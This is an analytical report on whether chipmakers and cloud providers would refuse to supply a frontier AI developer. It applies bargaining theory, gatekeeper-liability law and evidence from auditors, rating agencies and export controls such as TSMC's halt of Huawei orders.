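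Owning shares in a developer does not necessarily give a supplier votes. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners". A trust with no financial interest in Anthropic can choose most of its directors, and a special share gives a company owned by the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Amazon and Google therefore cannot vote to change what Anthropic does, even though they could lose a great deal of money if it fails. They can sell their shares, but selling just before an unannounced supply cutoff could expose them to a charge of insider trading.

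Amazon and Google can influence Anthropic because it depends on each of them for both capital and business. Before the share sale, PitchBook (2026) pointed out that they were its largest investors as well as its largest business partners. A threat to withhold the next investment might change Anthropic's behaviour without either company cutting off its computing. That threat would be weaker now that Anthropic can raise money from the public.

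Microsoft's experience with OpenAI in November 2023 suggests that suppliers may not use such influence to restrain a developer. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, Microsoft learned of the decision only shortly before the public, even though it had committed about $13 billion to the company. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman and any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow him, and within days he was back in charge of OpenAI. Microsoft had used the considerable power its investment gave it to keep the company going under the leader it preferred. The board had not accused Altman of building a dangerous model, so the episode is only indirect evidence of how Microsoft would respond to such an accusation.

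A shareholder has a financial reason to prevent a disaster, since lawsuits or new laws could destroy the developer's value. But its loss as a shareholder is ordinarily limited to the value of its shares. If Amazon has invested $13 billion in a developer whose AI causes $500 billion of damage, it can lose at most the $13 billion and any gains on those shares, and other people bear most of the rest. A stake therefore gives a supplier a reason to worry about accidents that would ruin the developer, but hardly any additional reason to worry about damage beyond the amount that would ruin it.

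## What bargaining theory predicts

Sales, shares and loans all give a supplier something to lose by refusing a developer. Whether that loss would stop it from refusing also depends on how much the developer needs the supplier, and on whether the supplier could find other customers and the developer other suppliers.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, built a theory of power from these ingredients. A depends on B more when A cares more about something B controls, and less when A can get it elsewhere. A's power over B then equals B's dependence on A:

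power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

Emerson defined A's power over B as the resistance in B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. Power in this sense belongs to a relationship, so calling a company powerful means little without saying over whom. Nvidia has much more power over a neocloud that has nothing else to rent out than over Google, which can use its own TPUs instead. OpenAI has far more power over Oracle than over Amazon, because its contract with Oracle is far larger relative to Oracle's yearly revenue than its contract with Amazon is relative to Amazon's.

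Dependence can be mutual, and Emerson argued that equal dependence does not eliminate the power each side has over the other. Two companies that need each other badly can each strongly influence what the other does.

In Emerson's theory, a cloud company that depends too heavily on a developer has four remedies. It can place less value on the developer's money, find other customers, make the developer want more of what it sells, or cut the developer off from other sources. CoreWeave found another customer when it signed Meta. Anthropic, as a buyer, similarly widened its options by spreading its work over several kinds of chip. Cutting a developer off from other sources normally takes a coalition, since a cloud company can't control whom its rivals serve.

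Emerson also described how a party that remains dependent can change its values so that meeting the other side's demands hurts less. A cloud company that needed a developer's business might come to sincerely believe that warnings about the developer's models were exaggerated.

Albert Hirschman had applied a similar idea to countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). His "influence effect" is the power a country gains when interrupting trade would hurt its partner more than itself. In the late 1930s, Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for only a percent or two of Germany's trade, so only Germany could threaten to stop trading.

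Anthropic and Nscale have a similarly lopsided relationship. Their agreements make up about 43% of Nscale's contracted business but equal about 5% of Anthropic's total commitments.

### What each side gets if the deal fails

Emerson deliberately left open how to measure dependence. Bargaining theory measures it in money, by asking what each side would get without a deal.

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a house sale. The seller will accept any price above £50,000 and the buyer will pay up to £70,000, so a sale creates a surplus of £20,000 for them to divide. If they are equally patient, they will probably split it equally and agree on £60,000.

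Now suppose the housing market might pick up while they are still talking, which would end the talks. The seller would then make a £3,000 profit by selling to someone else, and the buyer would gain £7,000 by buying another house. Neither would accept less than this from the other, so they have only the remaining £10,000 to bargain over. If they split that equally, the seller's profit is £3,000 + £5,000 = £8,000 and the price is £58,000.

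In general, let V be the total gain from a deal, *s* what the supplier would get without it and *d* what the developer would get without it. If they bargain equally well, the supplier gets

*s* + ½(V − *s* − *d*).

A more patient or less risk-averse supplier gets more than half of the amount in brackets.

The rule changes a little when one side can leave at any time for a definite alternative, which economists call an outside option. If the seller expects £60,000 from this buyer, a standing offer of £59,000 from someone else doesn't raise the price, because the seller wouldn't take it, but an offer of £62,000 raises the price to £62,000. Muthoo concludes that an outside option helps only if it is worth more than its owner would get without it.

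Under both rules, the two sides trade if V is greater than *s* + *d* and don't if it is smaller. Bargaining power mainly affects the price. A supplier that can charge a desperate developer a high price has more to lose by refusing, so its strong bargaining position could make it less willing to refuse.

### What it would cost to refuse a 15% customer

Suppose a government asks Nvidia to stop supplying a customer that provides 15% of its revenue, about as much as each of its largest direct customers did in mid-2026. That customer would have accounted for about $17.4 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion revenue in the October 2026 quarter, or $13.0 billion of gross profit at a 75% gross margin.

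The cost of refusing depends on how many of the customer's chips other buyers would take:

cost = (1 − share resold) × gross margin × customer's revenue.

If other buyers took 90% of the chips at the same price, Nvidia would lose $1.3 billion of gross profit in the quarter, or 1.5% of the total. If they took only 20%, it would lose $10.4 billion, or 12%. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger customer.

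| Customer's share of revenue | Others take 90% | Others take 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $0.4 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 15% | $1.3 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 30% | $2.6 billion | $20.8 billion |

During a shortage, Nvidia would lose less by refusing a customer that provides 30% of its revenue than it would lose during a glut by refusing one that provides 5%. Whether a supplier would refuse a customer therefore depends at least as much on the state of the market as on the customer's share of revenue.

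The glut figures are probably too low. If Nvidia had already made the unsold chips and never found a buyer, it would also lose their production cost, raising the loss from $10.4 billion to $13.9 billion. It might also have to cut prices to find new buyers. Even if it resold every chip, charging all its customers 10% less would cost it $11.6 billion a quarter.

Demand for Nvidia's chips exceeded supply in mid-2026, which put the company nearer the 90% column. If it were asked to stop supplying several developers at once, it would move towards the 20% column even in a shortage, because the most likely buyers for one developer's chips are the other developers.

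Size may also reduce a buyer's power when suppliers have limited capacity, according to Oxera's *Empirical analysis of buyer power*. A startup that loses its cloud provider might find a few hundred chips elsewhere, but OpenAI would need more than a million.

### Data centres built for one customer

A chipmaker can sell its next batch of chips to another customer, but a cloud company has already spent its money on a data centre. In *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) analysed what happens after a company makes an investment that is worth more to one trading partner than to any other.

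In one example, an owner rents a printing press to a publisher for $5,500 a day. The owner breaks even, because running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying off the investment takes $4,000. Another publisher would pay $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and demand a lower price. The owner will accept anything above $3,500, so the publisher can extract up to $2,000 a day. If there were no second publisher, the owner could only move the press, which would then be worth $1,000 a day after running costs, and the first publisher could extract up to $3,000.

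The owner of the press can also threaten the newspaper. Missing a day's edition loses the newspaper a lot of money, so the owner could invent a breakdown and ask for more money. Klein and colleagues note that a threat to remove the press is credible even when it is illegal, because the damage comes long before a court can act. Anthropic would be in a similar position if a cloud company switched off the machines Anthropic uses and the two went to court.

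The $2,000 is also what the owner would lose each day by refusing to print for the first publisher. The same sum therefore measures both a customer's leverage over its supplier and what the supplier would lose by refusing that customer. If SpaceX could re-let Anthropic's capacity for only two thirds of the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic pays, refusing Anthropic would cost it about $1 billion a month.

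The economist Peter Klein warns in *Plasticity and Asset Specificity* (2007) against confusing a specialised asset with one tied to a single customer. A machine that makes only one kind of screw is highly specialised, but its owner doesn't depend on any one customer if many firms want that screw. AI data centres are useful for little besides AI, but in a shortage several developers would be willing to rent any given one. In a slump those other renters could disappear, leaving the owner of even an ordinary data centre dependent on its current tenant.

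Some sites depend on one customer even when demand is strong, for example because only that customer has the software to use the chips installed there. Debt makes the owner more dependent on that customer, since the owner has to keep paying interest while looking for a new one.

Long-term contracts are the usual protection, but they can't cover every contingency, and lawsuits are slow. Klein and colleagues argue that firms also behave well because a partner they cheated would take its future business elsewhere. The same concern could discourage a cloud company from cutting off one developer, since other developers might then take their business elsewhere. They might forgive a refusal that a court or regulator had ordered, however.

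The other protection is to own the asset. Newspapers generally own their presses because they can't wait for an outside printer, while book publishers generally don't. The theory predicts that developers who came to expect refusals would spread their orders across more suppliers, build their own data centres and design their own chips, which would leave suppliers with less to withhold the next time.

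### Buyers too large to lose

Large customers can also be in a weak bargaining position because the supplier needs them so much. Raskovich (2003), in *Pivotal Buyers and Bargaining Position*, calls a buyer pivotal if the supplier would not produce at all without it. If the other buyers' payments don't cover the supplier's costs, a pivotal buyer has to make up the difference or go without.

Suppose a data centre costs $50 billion and three developers want to use it. It is worth $80 billion to the largest and $30 billion to each of the others. If every developer splits its gain equally with the supplier, the two smaller developers pay $15 billion each, leaving $20 billion of the cost uncovered. The largest has to cover that and then split its remaining gain of $60 billion, so it pays $50 billion in total. If the others had covered the full cost, it would have paid only $40 billion.

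This result assumes that large buyers bargain no better than small ones. *Asymmetric Bargaining Power and Pivotal Buyers* (Adilov and Alexander, 2002), written for the US communications regulator, drops that assumption. In its example, a supplier has costs of 50 and three buyers value its product at 80, 56 and 40. If they keep 80%, 40% and 30% of the gains, respectively, the highest-valuation buyer pays only 16, the middle one, who is pivotal, pays 36, and the lowest-valuation buyer pays 28. A bigger company might well bargain better, for instance because it knows more about prices or can wait longer.

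*Buyer Power and Mutual Dependency in a Model of Negotiations* (Inderst and Montez, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In its model, a larger buyer pays a higher price per unit when buyers' bargaining power is low, and a lower price otherwise. A buyer's size in this model makes the buyer and supplier depend more on each other, but does not in itself give the buyer power.

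Raskovich's argument applies best before construction. A neocloud that won't build without Anthropic can demand large minimum payments, and it still loses little by refusing. Once it has borrowed the money and built the site, it bears those costs whether Anthropic stays or leaves. A supplier that wants safety conditions should therefore ask for them before it commits its money, as a lender would.

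### Suppliers as gatekeepers

Legal scholars use the term "gatekeeper" for a private firm that can prevent another's misconduct by withholding its services. An auditor, for example, can keep a company from selling shares on false accounts by refusing to sign the accounts. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should hold such firms liable for misconduct that they neither started nor mainly profited from.

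Kraakman's answer sets four conditions:

- Penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it enough.
- Gatekeepers lack sufficient reasons of their own to step in.
- Gatekeepers can stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer's other options.
- The law can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Ordinary penalties might well fail to deter frontier AI developers, since a model could do more damage than its developer could pay for. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) analyses this problem for platforms that connect firms with users. It finds no need to make the platform liable if a harmful firm must pay for all the damage it causes and can afford to. If the firm can't afford to, making the platform liable for the rest gives the platform a reason to charge more and to audit the firms it serves. A cloud company that might have to pay part of the damages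 for a disaster caused by a developer would have similar reasons to check what it was hosting.

Detection is harder. Auditors see a client's books, but a cloud company usually doesn't know what a customer's model can do, and it can't rely on the customer to tell it. In Muthoo's account of one-sided information, the owner of a bad house has a reason to pass it off as a good one, so buyers discount whatever the owner tells them. A developer with a dangerous model likewise has a reason to call it safe, and competitors have a reason to say a developer's model is dangerous even when it isn't.

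Even gatekeepers with clear legal duties often perform poorly. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch 2017) lists familiar problems with law firms, investment banks and accountants. These firms depend financially on the clients they monitor, and they may care more about escaping liability than preventing wrongdoing. When several work on the same deal, each can leave gaps that the others do not fill. Similarly, Nvidia could assume that cloud companies check how developers use its chips, while the cloud companies assume that regulators do.

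Muthoo describes an extreme case in which a thief steals $1 million and every policeman takes bribes. A policeman who reports the thief gets nothing, so the two split the money. Raising the penalty for theft changes neither the size of the bribe nor the thief's decision to steal. If only the developer is punished, a chip supplier likewise has little reason to stop selling to it, although selling chips is not taking bribes.

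A penalty on the supplier works better, although the developer might pay the supplier enough to offset it. Suppose Nvidia would lose $1.3 billion by refusing and expects to pay $2 billion in fines if it keeps supplying. At the current price, it should refuse. But if the chips were worth $10 billion more to the developer than its best alternative, the developer could offer Nvidia another $1 billion and still be $9 billion better off. The two could reach a profitable deal unless the expected fine exceeded $11.3 billion. Prison sentences and the loss of export licences are probably better deterrents, because a customer can't easily compensate a supplier for them.

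### If one supplier refuses, another may step in

The hardest of Kraakman's conditions for cloud companies to meet is that the wrongdoer can't get around a refusal by going elsewhere. If Amazon refused to supply Anthropic, Google or Microsoft could take over some of the computing work.

Cloud companies that want a developer stopped can face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two of them each earn $3 billion from the developer and would each pay $4 billion to stop it. If both refuse to supply it, each is $1 billion better off than if both supply it. If only one refuses, it loses $3 billion, the other gains $3 billion by taking over its business, and the developer carries on. Each company is better off supplying whatever the other does, so both supply, although both would prefer that neither did.

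When one cloud company refuses to supply an AI developer, a shortage of computing makes it harder for rivals to take the developer on, because they have no idle machines. But the refusal may itself free up room at a rival. If Amazon rented the machines Anthropic uses to OpenAI instead, OpenAI might need less from Microsoft, and Microsoft would then have room for Anthropic. Such a refusal moves computing around more than it reduces the total, though moving a large AI project could still delay the developer by months.

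A binding order to all cloud companies removes the dilemma, since none of them would lose business to a rival. A voluntary agreement, which is an example of Emerson's coalition, could do the same. But competitors that jointly refuse to serve a customer risk breaking US antitrust law, and a developer with billions at stake would probably sue.

The problem is smaller further up the supply chain. A competitor would need years to build factories that could replace TSMC's. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could each take over some of another's memory orders, but when all three are sold out, they can do so only by supplying less to other customers. A refusal by TSMC or the memory makers would therefore be hard to get around, but it would also be hard to limit to a single developer.

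### Fear and better offers

Suppliers may also refuse because they fear what the customer's AI will do. Suppose a disaster would reduce Nvidia's value by $500 billion. Giving up $1.3 billion would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of a disaster by more than about a quarter of a percentage point, and giving up $10.4 billion would be worthwhile if it cut the chance by more than about two percentage points.

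If another supplier would step in, refusing would hardly change the risk of harm, so even a frightened supplier might see no point in it. Each supplier would also prefer that somebody else bear the cost of refusing. But executives may care about more than their company's value, especially if they think the danger extends to their own families, and bargaining models usually leave out such motives.

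A developer whose AI made it rich could make refusal more costly by offering higher prices. If the 15% customer paid 50% more for the same chips, Nvidia would earn another $8.7 billion a quarter from it, nearly all profit. Refusing to supply it during a shortage would then cost $10.0 billion instead of $1.3 billion, almost as much as in a glut. The developer might be able to pay the most when outsiders most wanted a supplier to refuse it.

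Suppliers could partly protect themselves against this temptation by committing in advance. Muthoo cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of union leaders who tell their members they will win $2 an hour. The leaders then can't accept much less without risking their jobs, and the employer knows it. A cloud company could similarly publish the conditions under which it would cut off any customer, and let a regulator penalize it for backing down. If developers believed the threat, they might change their behaviour before the company had to carry it out. But if they had made equally firm promises to their own investors, the two sides could reach a stalemate.

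### When a supplier should refuse

Putting these pieces together, a supplier that cares about its own costs and benefits should refuse when

*f* + *h* > (1 − *r*)*mR* + *e* + *k*.

On the left, *f* is the legal penalty the supplier expects for continuing to supply, and *h* is the value it places on the harm that refusing would prevent. On the right, *R* is the customer's revenue at normal prices, *m* is the gross margin, *r* is the share of the goods that others would buy, and *e* is any extra payment the customer offers. The last term, *k*, covers damages for breach of contract, losses on shares and loans, and lost future business.

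The formula predicts that most suppliers would obey a well-enforced order during a shortage. Without an order, it predicts that a supplier would rarely refuse a large customer in a slump, because (1 − *r*)*mR* would be large and *f* would be zero. A request is most likely to succeed when the supplier can resell nearly everything, owns little of the customer and has no close rival.

Statistical studies of firms with large clients can test whether dependence changes behaviour at all, and cases such as TSMC's halt to Huawei's orders can test the effect of legal penalties. It would count against the theory if suppliers often kept serving a customer despite penalties much larger than the profits at stake, or if suppliers who could easily resell their goods were no readier to grant requests than those who couldn't.

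No single case can refute the theory, because nobody can observe *h*. If a supplier refused at enormous cost, a defender could reply that the supplier must have been very afraid. A fair test would compare suppliers that received the same warning about the same customer, and would estimate their penalties and chances of resale before anyone knew which had refused.

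## Statistical studies of firms that depend on large clients

Chip and cloud companies have rarely had to decide whether to drop a large customer, so there are few cases to study statistically. But auditors and credit-rating agencies decide every year whether to give important clients bad news, so researchers can check whether they treat those clients more leniently than minor ones. Auditors generally seem to have shown large clients little leniency, while rating agencies showed them a good deal. Studies of ordinary suppliers mostly measure what it costs to depend on a customer or to lose one.

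### Auditors and struggling clients

An auditor that seriously doubts whether a company can survive another year must add a warning, known as a going-concern opinion, to its report. Companies that receive this warning are more likely to change auditors, so an auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to leave it out.

Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, looked for this kind of leniency among 6,747 US companies audited by the Big Five accounting firms for the 1996 financial year. They measured each client's importance to the local office that audited it, because even the largest client made up less than 0.2% of the total sales audited by a whole Big Five firm. The average client made up about 8% of its office's total.

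Of these companies, 2,439 had made a loss or had negative cash flow, and 224 of those received a going-concern warning. After allowing for financial distress, size and earlier warnings, Reynolds and Francis found that clients that mattered more to their audit office were slightly more likely to receive one. Their estimate implies that a ten-percentage-point increase in a client's share of the office would raise its chance of a warning from about 9% to 10%. This is weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a pattern that strong about 6% of the time.

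They found firmer evidence in accruals, the estimates that make a company's reported profit differ from the cash it received, such as how many customers will never pay. Managers can use accruals to make profits look higher or smoother. Among 4,952 companies, a client whose share of its audit office's business was ten percentage points larger had unexplained accruals smaller by about 0.4% of its assets, compared with an average of 8.7%. The auditors apparently gave their most important clients a little less room to adjust their profits.

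### Why lawsuits and reputation can outweigh fees

Reynolds and Francis attribute this to what an auditor stands to lose. A lawsuit over a fall of only 10% in General Motors' market value would have claimed more than any Big Five firm's annual worldwide revenue. Auditors also lose other business after a scandal. An earlier study they cite found that offices whose audits the SEC had faulted were worse at keeping and winning clients than the same firm's other offices.

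Suppose a client pays its auditor $2 million a year, and a lenient report would add one percentage point to the chance of a $500 million lawsuit against the auditor. The expected cost of leniency is $5 million, more than twice the annual fee. A client ten times as large would pay more, but its shareholders could also sue for far more, so the auditor has no obvious reason to be more lenient with it.

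The study's measure of client importance is crude, however. Reynolds and Francis had no fee data, so they took the logarithm of each client's sales and divided it by the sum of the logarithms for all the office's listed clients. In an office with two clients, one with sales of $1 billion and the other with $10 million, the larger would count for 60% of the office and the smaller for 40%. The measure therefore mostly reflects how few listed clients an office has. *The effect of big four office size on audit quality* later found that larger offices were stricter, even after allowing for each client's relative size. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that auditors are strictest where they have the fewest clients.

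Francis may also have been biased. He held a professorship named after KPMG, one of the Big Five, and sent the paper to the SEC while it was considering whether to ban audit firms from consulting for the companies they audit.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, used actual fees, which US companies had begun to publish in 2001. They found that going-concern opinions had no significant link to audit fees, to non-audit fees such as consulting, or to total fees. Like Reynolds and Francis, they thought that market incentives such as reputation and the risk of lawsuits kept auditors honest.

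*Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* suggests that such results may also arise because the usual measures of audit quality are too weak to detect leniency. Fewer than 4% of the companies in Reynolds and Francis's full sample received a going-concern opinion. If auditors had softened a few dozen reports for important clients, a study of this kind could easily have missed it.

Some later studies did find a link, though not always in the same direction. Kao, Li and Zhang, in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions?*, revisited a finding that US auditors had become stricter with important clients by 2003, just after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened auditing rules. They extended the data to 2011 and found little association after 2003, so the strictness was probably a temporary reaction to public scrutiny.

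Geiger, Basioudis and DeLange found that auditors in Australia who earned more from non-audit services issued fewer going-concern opinions to struggling clients. These auditors may have been lenient, or, as the profession has long argued, auditors who advise a company may know it better and so give fewer needless warnings.

Averages can also hide the rare failures that matter most. In 2000 Enron paid Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, about $52 million for auditing and consulting. Andersen approved accounts that concealed much of Enron's debt. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen collapsed the following year. The risk of such a collapse is supposed to keep auditors strict, but it did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

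Refusing is part of an auditor's job. The law requires listed companies to buy audits, professional standards specify when auditors should object, and investors can sue an auditor that fails to. A chipmaker has no duty to refuse a customer unless a law creates one, and someone harmed by an AI model would probably struggle to sue Nvidia for lawfully selling chips to its developer. The auditor studies therefore suggest that legal risk can outweigh the loss of a client, but they provide little evidence about suppliers that face no such risk.

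Auditors also depended much less on any one client than some AI suppliers do. Reynolds and Francis cite an Australian auditing standard which suggested that no client should regularly provide more than 15% of an office's fees. Each of Nvidia's three largest direct customers provided roughly 15% of the whole company's revenue in the first half of its 2027 financial year, and OpenAI is due to provide a far larger share of Oracle's.

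### Credit-rating agencies and their best customers

Credit-rating agencies assess how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Until the 1970s investors paid for the ratings, but now the issuer of the debt pays. An agency typically earns its full fee only if it publishes the rating, so an issuer that dislikes the result can go to another agency.

The clearest evidence that rating agencies favour large clients comes from structured debt, in which a bank pools mortgages or other loans and sells claims on the pool. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that during the boom of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on US mortgage securities from large issuers than on similarly rated ones from small issuers. The large issuers' securities also later lost more value. Investors seem to have suspected that the agencies were too generous to their biggest clients,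 but large issuers might also have sold riskier securities whose faults the agencies honestly missed.

In *Structured Debt Ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) tested the ratings more directly by studying 672 deals, nearly all European, that 157 issuers sold between 1999 and 2011. Moody's, S&P and Fitch often rated the same deal, so the sample contained 1,404 pairs of a deal and an agency. For each pair, they added up how much of the issuer's debt the agency rated in the 12 months around the deal. They also converted the agency's ratings of all the deal's parts into the extra interest investors normally demanded for such ratings.

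The same issuer gave different amounts of work to different agencies, which made it possible to compare how those agencies treated it. Over the period, for example, Bank of America had S&P rate $157 billion of its debt and Fitch $89 billion. An issuer's general reputation or skill can't explain why one agency would rate it more favourably than another.

When an issuer did about four times as much business with an agency (an increase of one standard deviation), the extra interest implied by the agency's ratings was 41% lower. That figure treats a change in logarithms as a percentage, and the exact conversion is about 34%. For an average deal, the difference was about four hundredths of a percentage point, or roughly $400,000 a year on $1 billion of debt. The pattern held for all three agencies and was stronger for deals with many parts, which are harder for outsiders to check.

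In a simpler comparison of several thousand deals, rating agencies gave their top clients' deals a larger AAA-rated share, although more of the underlying loans were overdue where data were available.

| Agency | AAA share, all deals | AAA share, top 10% of clients | Loans overdue, all deals | Loans overdue, top 10% of clients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moody's | 67% | 74% | 1.2% | 1.4% |
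| S&P | 65% | 72% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Fitch | 76% | 80% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The main rival explanation is that generous ratings brought in the business, instead of the other way round. Efing and Hau tried several periods for measuring shared business, but all of them included months after the agency had rated the deal. Issuers may have returned to whichever agency had rated their deals most generously. In that case, leniency would have won an agency business even if it never bent its standards for a particular client.

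Commercial staff had some influence over how S&P rated debt. Efing and Hau quote a 2004 memorandum that gave the managers responsible for "the commercial relationship with clients" a role in discussions of rating criteria. The US Justice Department later used the memorandum in a lawsuit. A cloud company could face the same conflict of interest if the executives who sell computing to a developer helped decide whether that developer was too dangerous to serve.

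The favouritism was also almost three times as strong in the boom of 2004 to 2006 as before 2004. This complicates bargaining theory's prediction that suppliers can refuse a customer most easily when demand is high. An agency could have replaced a lost client during the boom, but because defaults were rare, it also had less reason to fear that anyone would expose an inaccurate rating. An AI boom could similarly make it easier for suppliers to replace a developer they refused, but also easier for them to dismiss warnings about its models.

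The European Union later tried to make favouritism harder. Since 2013 issuers of structured debt have needed at least two ratings, and agencies have had to send their ratings to a public platform where investors can compare them. Karimov, Kara and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Regulatory Changes on Rating Shopping and Rating Catering Behavior*, examined 12,469 parts of European deals from 1998 to 2018. They treated identical ratings from every agency as a possible sign that the agencies were giving the issuer what it wanted. Investors stopped pricing such agreement as a risk after the reforms. Karimov and colleagues leave open whether the rules or the shock of the financial crisis caused the change, and investors' suspicions are only indirect evidence of what the agencies did.

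Rating agencies resemble AI suppliers more closely than auditors do, because a few issuers dealt repeatedly with a few agencies and provided much of their income. But to go against an issuer, an agency only had to publish a lower rating. A cloud company that cut off a developer would harm the developer far more and provoke a much stronger response.

### Profits and loans when a few customers dominate

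Ordinary suppliers can be more profitable when they depend on a few customers. Patatoukas (2012), in *Customer-Base Concentration*, studied US suppliers between 1977 and 2006, using the disclosures that listed companies have to make about their large customers. He measured concentration with an index much like the one used above for Nvidia. Suppliers with more concentrated sales earned higher returns on their assets, apparently because they had lower running costs per dollar of sales and used their assets more efficiently.

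Well-run suppliers may simply attract large customers, and suppliers that go bankrupt after losing one drop out of the data. Irvine, Park and Yıldızhan (2016) also found that customer concentration was associated with lower profits early in a relationship and higher profits later. A supplier may therefore have invested heavily in serving a developer without yet earning much from it, which would make losing that developer especially costly.

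*Customer Concentration and Loan Contract Terms* (Campello and Gao, 2017) found that banks charged higher interest rates to US companies that depended on a few large customers, lent to them for shorter periods and attached more conditions to the loans. These terms may partly reflect other risks that the data don't capture. If banks do charge more because a borrower could lose a big customer, a heavily indebted neocloud that chose to drop one could find its next loan much more expensive.

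None of these studies includes a case of a supplier refusing a customer. They help estimate what a supplier has at stake, but don't show whether it would put safety first.

### What export controls cost American suppliers

The US government has often ordered suppliers to stop selling to particular customers, by listing foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured what happened to suppliers when their Chinese customers were listed. The share-price results cover 156 suppliers between 2010 and 2022. The results on sales and jobs compare 126 affected suppliers with other similar-sized exporters to China in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after.

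| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- |
| Share price over the next 20 days, relative to what the market would predict | 2.5% lower |
| Revenue | 8.6% lower |
| Earnings before interest and tax | lower by 25% of their average |
| Cash flow | lower by 20% of its average |
| Employees | 6.6% fewer |
| Capital spending | no significant change |

The fall in share prices cost suppliers an average of $857 million each in market value, or about $130 billion in total. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* reports a similar fall of 2.93% for US suppliers, and a rise of 3.48% for the Chinese suppliers of the same customers. Banks also charged affected suppliers more for loans and lent to them for shorter periods.

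The US-China trade war of 2018 and 2019 probably doesn't explain the difference between the affected suppliers and other exporters to China, because its tariffs should have hit both groups. But the other exporters may have picked up Chinese customers that the affected suppliers dropped, which would exaggerate the difference. Crosignani and colleagues also left 17 suppliers out of their main yearly estimates because those firms' shares had reacted more strongly to a later listing than to the first. They report similar but less precise results when they include these suppliers.

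The suppliers did not replace the customers they lost. Over the three years after a listing, their total number of customers fell, their number of American customers didn't change significantly, and the share of their customers in Europe or allied Asian countries didn't rise. These customer counts don't show whether existing customers ordered more, but revenue also fell, so any extra orders didn't make up for the lost sales.

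For Nvidia, this points towards the more expensive end of the earlier estimates, in which other buyers take only 20% of the withheld chips. But the study's financial data end in 2022, so few of its suppliers can have had customers queuing for their products as Nvidia did in 2026. During a shortage Nvidia would probably do much better than those suppliers did, though their experience may be a fair guide in a slump.

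The listed Chinese companies adjusted more successfully. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their number of suppliers didn't change significantly. Revenue also rose at suppliers outside the United States that already sold to them. So the American companies bore much of the cost of refusing while rivals took some of the business, as in the prisoner's dilemma between cloud companies. However, the number of suppliers doesn't measure whether the replacements were as good, and an AI developer might find leading chips much harder to replace than most of the goods in this study.

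American suppliers generally seem to have obeyed the law. They ended more relationships with Chinese customers after a listing, but this evidence comes from sources such as company filings and press releases, where a firm is unlikely to disclose an illegal sale. Many also went further than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on the lists, and formed at least 60% fewer new ones.

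Crosignani and colleagues suggest that suppliers feared unlisted customers would be listed later, or would pass goods on to listed ones, which could make the supplier liable. A chipmaker under a similar order to stop supplying one AI developer might also drop neoclouds that could rent chips to it. That would make the order harder to evade, but companies unconnected to the developer could lose their supply.

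## Cases in which governments ordered suppliers to stop

Since 2019 the United States and its allies have ordered several chip suppliers to stop serving large Chinese customers. TSMC, ASML and Nvidia stopped when an order clearly applied to them, but kept selling whatever the orders still allowed. ASML and Nvidia also argued publicly against the rules. The three companies' experience helps test two predictions of bargaining theory, that legal penalties outweigh lost sales and that a supplier loses little by refusing a customer when other buyers are waiting.

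### TSMC and Huawei

TSMC used to make the processors that Huawei, the Chinese phone and network equipment company, designed for its own products. Huawei is probably the buyer listed as Customer B in TSMC's 2019 annual report. Customer B accounted for 8% of TSMC's revenue in 2018 and 14% in 2019, when it spent NT$152.9 billion (about $5 billion).

It isn't certain that Huawei was the customer, besides Apple, that TSMC reported at 12% of its 2020 revenue. Credit Suisse estimates reproduced by DV Hardware gave Huawei only 8.9% and ranked it third, behind Apple and Qualcomm. But those estimates put only Apple above 10%, so they must be too low for the 12% customer.

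The first American restriction made little difference to TSMC. In May 2019 the US government began requiring licences for sales of American goods to Huawei. TSMC concluded that its chips contained too little American technology to need one, and kept supplying Huawei. If Customer B was Huawei, TSMC's sales to it rose by 82% that year.

In May 2020 the government extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American tools, and in August it widened the rule again. TSMC uses American machines throughout its factories, so it could no longer claim to be exempt. The May rule gave manufacturers 120 days to finish work in progress. TSMC took no new orders from Huawei, delivered what it could, and stopped all shipments to the company on September 15, 2020, according to TSMC's 2020 annual report.

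Huawei seems to have used the delay to stockpile. TSMC's customer table lists NT$167.4 billion in spending by Customer B in 2020. If Customer B was Huawei, it spent all of that in eight and a half months, a monthly rate about 55% higher than in 2019.

TSMC's revenue rose 25% in 2020, to NT$1,339 billion. Customers other than Customer B spent about NT$255 billion more than in 2019, well above Customer B's entire spending that year. In 2021, TSMC's first full year without Huawei, revenue rose another 18.5%.

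Complying cost TSMC little because demand from other customers was strong. Phone makers provided more than half of its revenue in the last quarter of 2020 (Caixin Global, 2021). Apple needed processors for a new iPhone, and Oppo and Xiaomi were stockpiling chips to take market share from Huawei.

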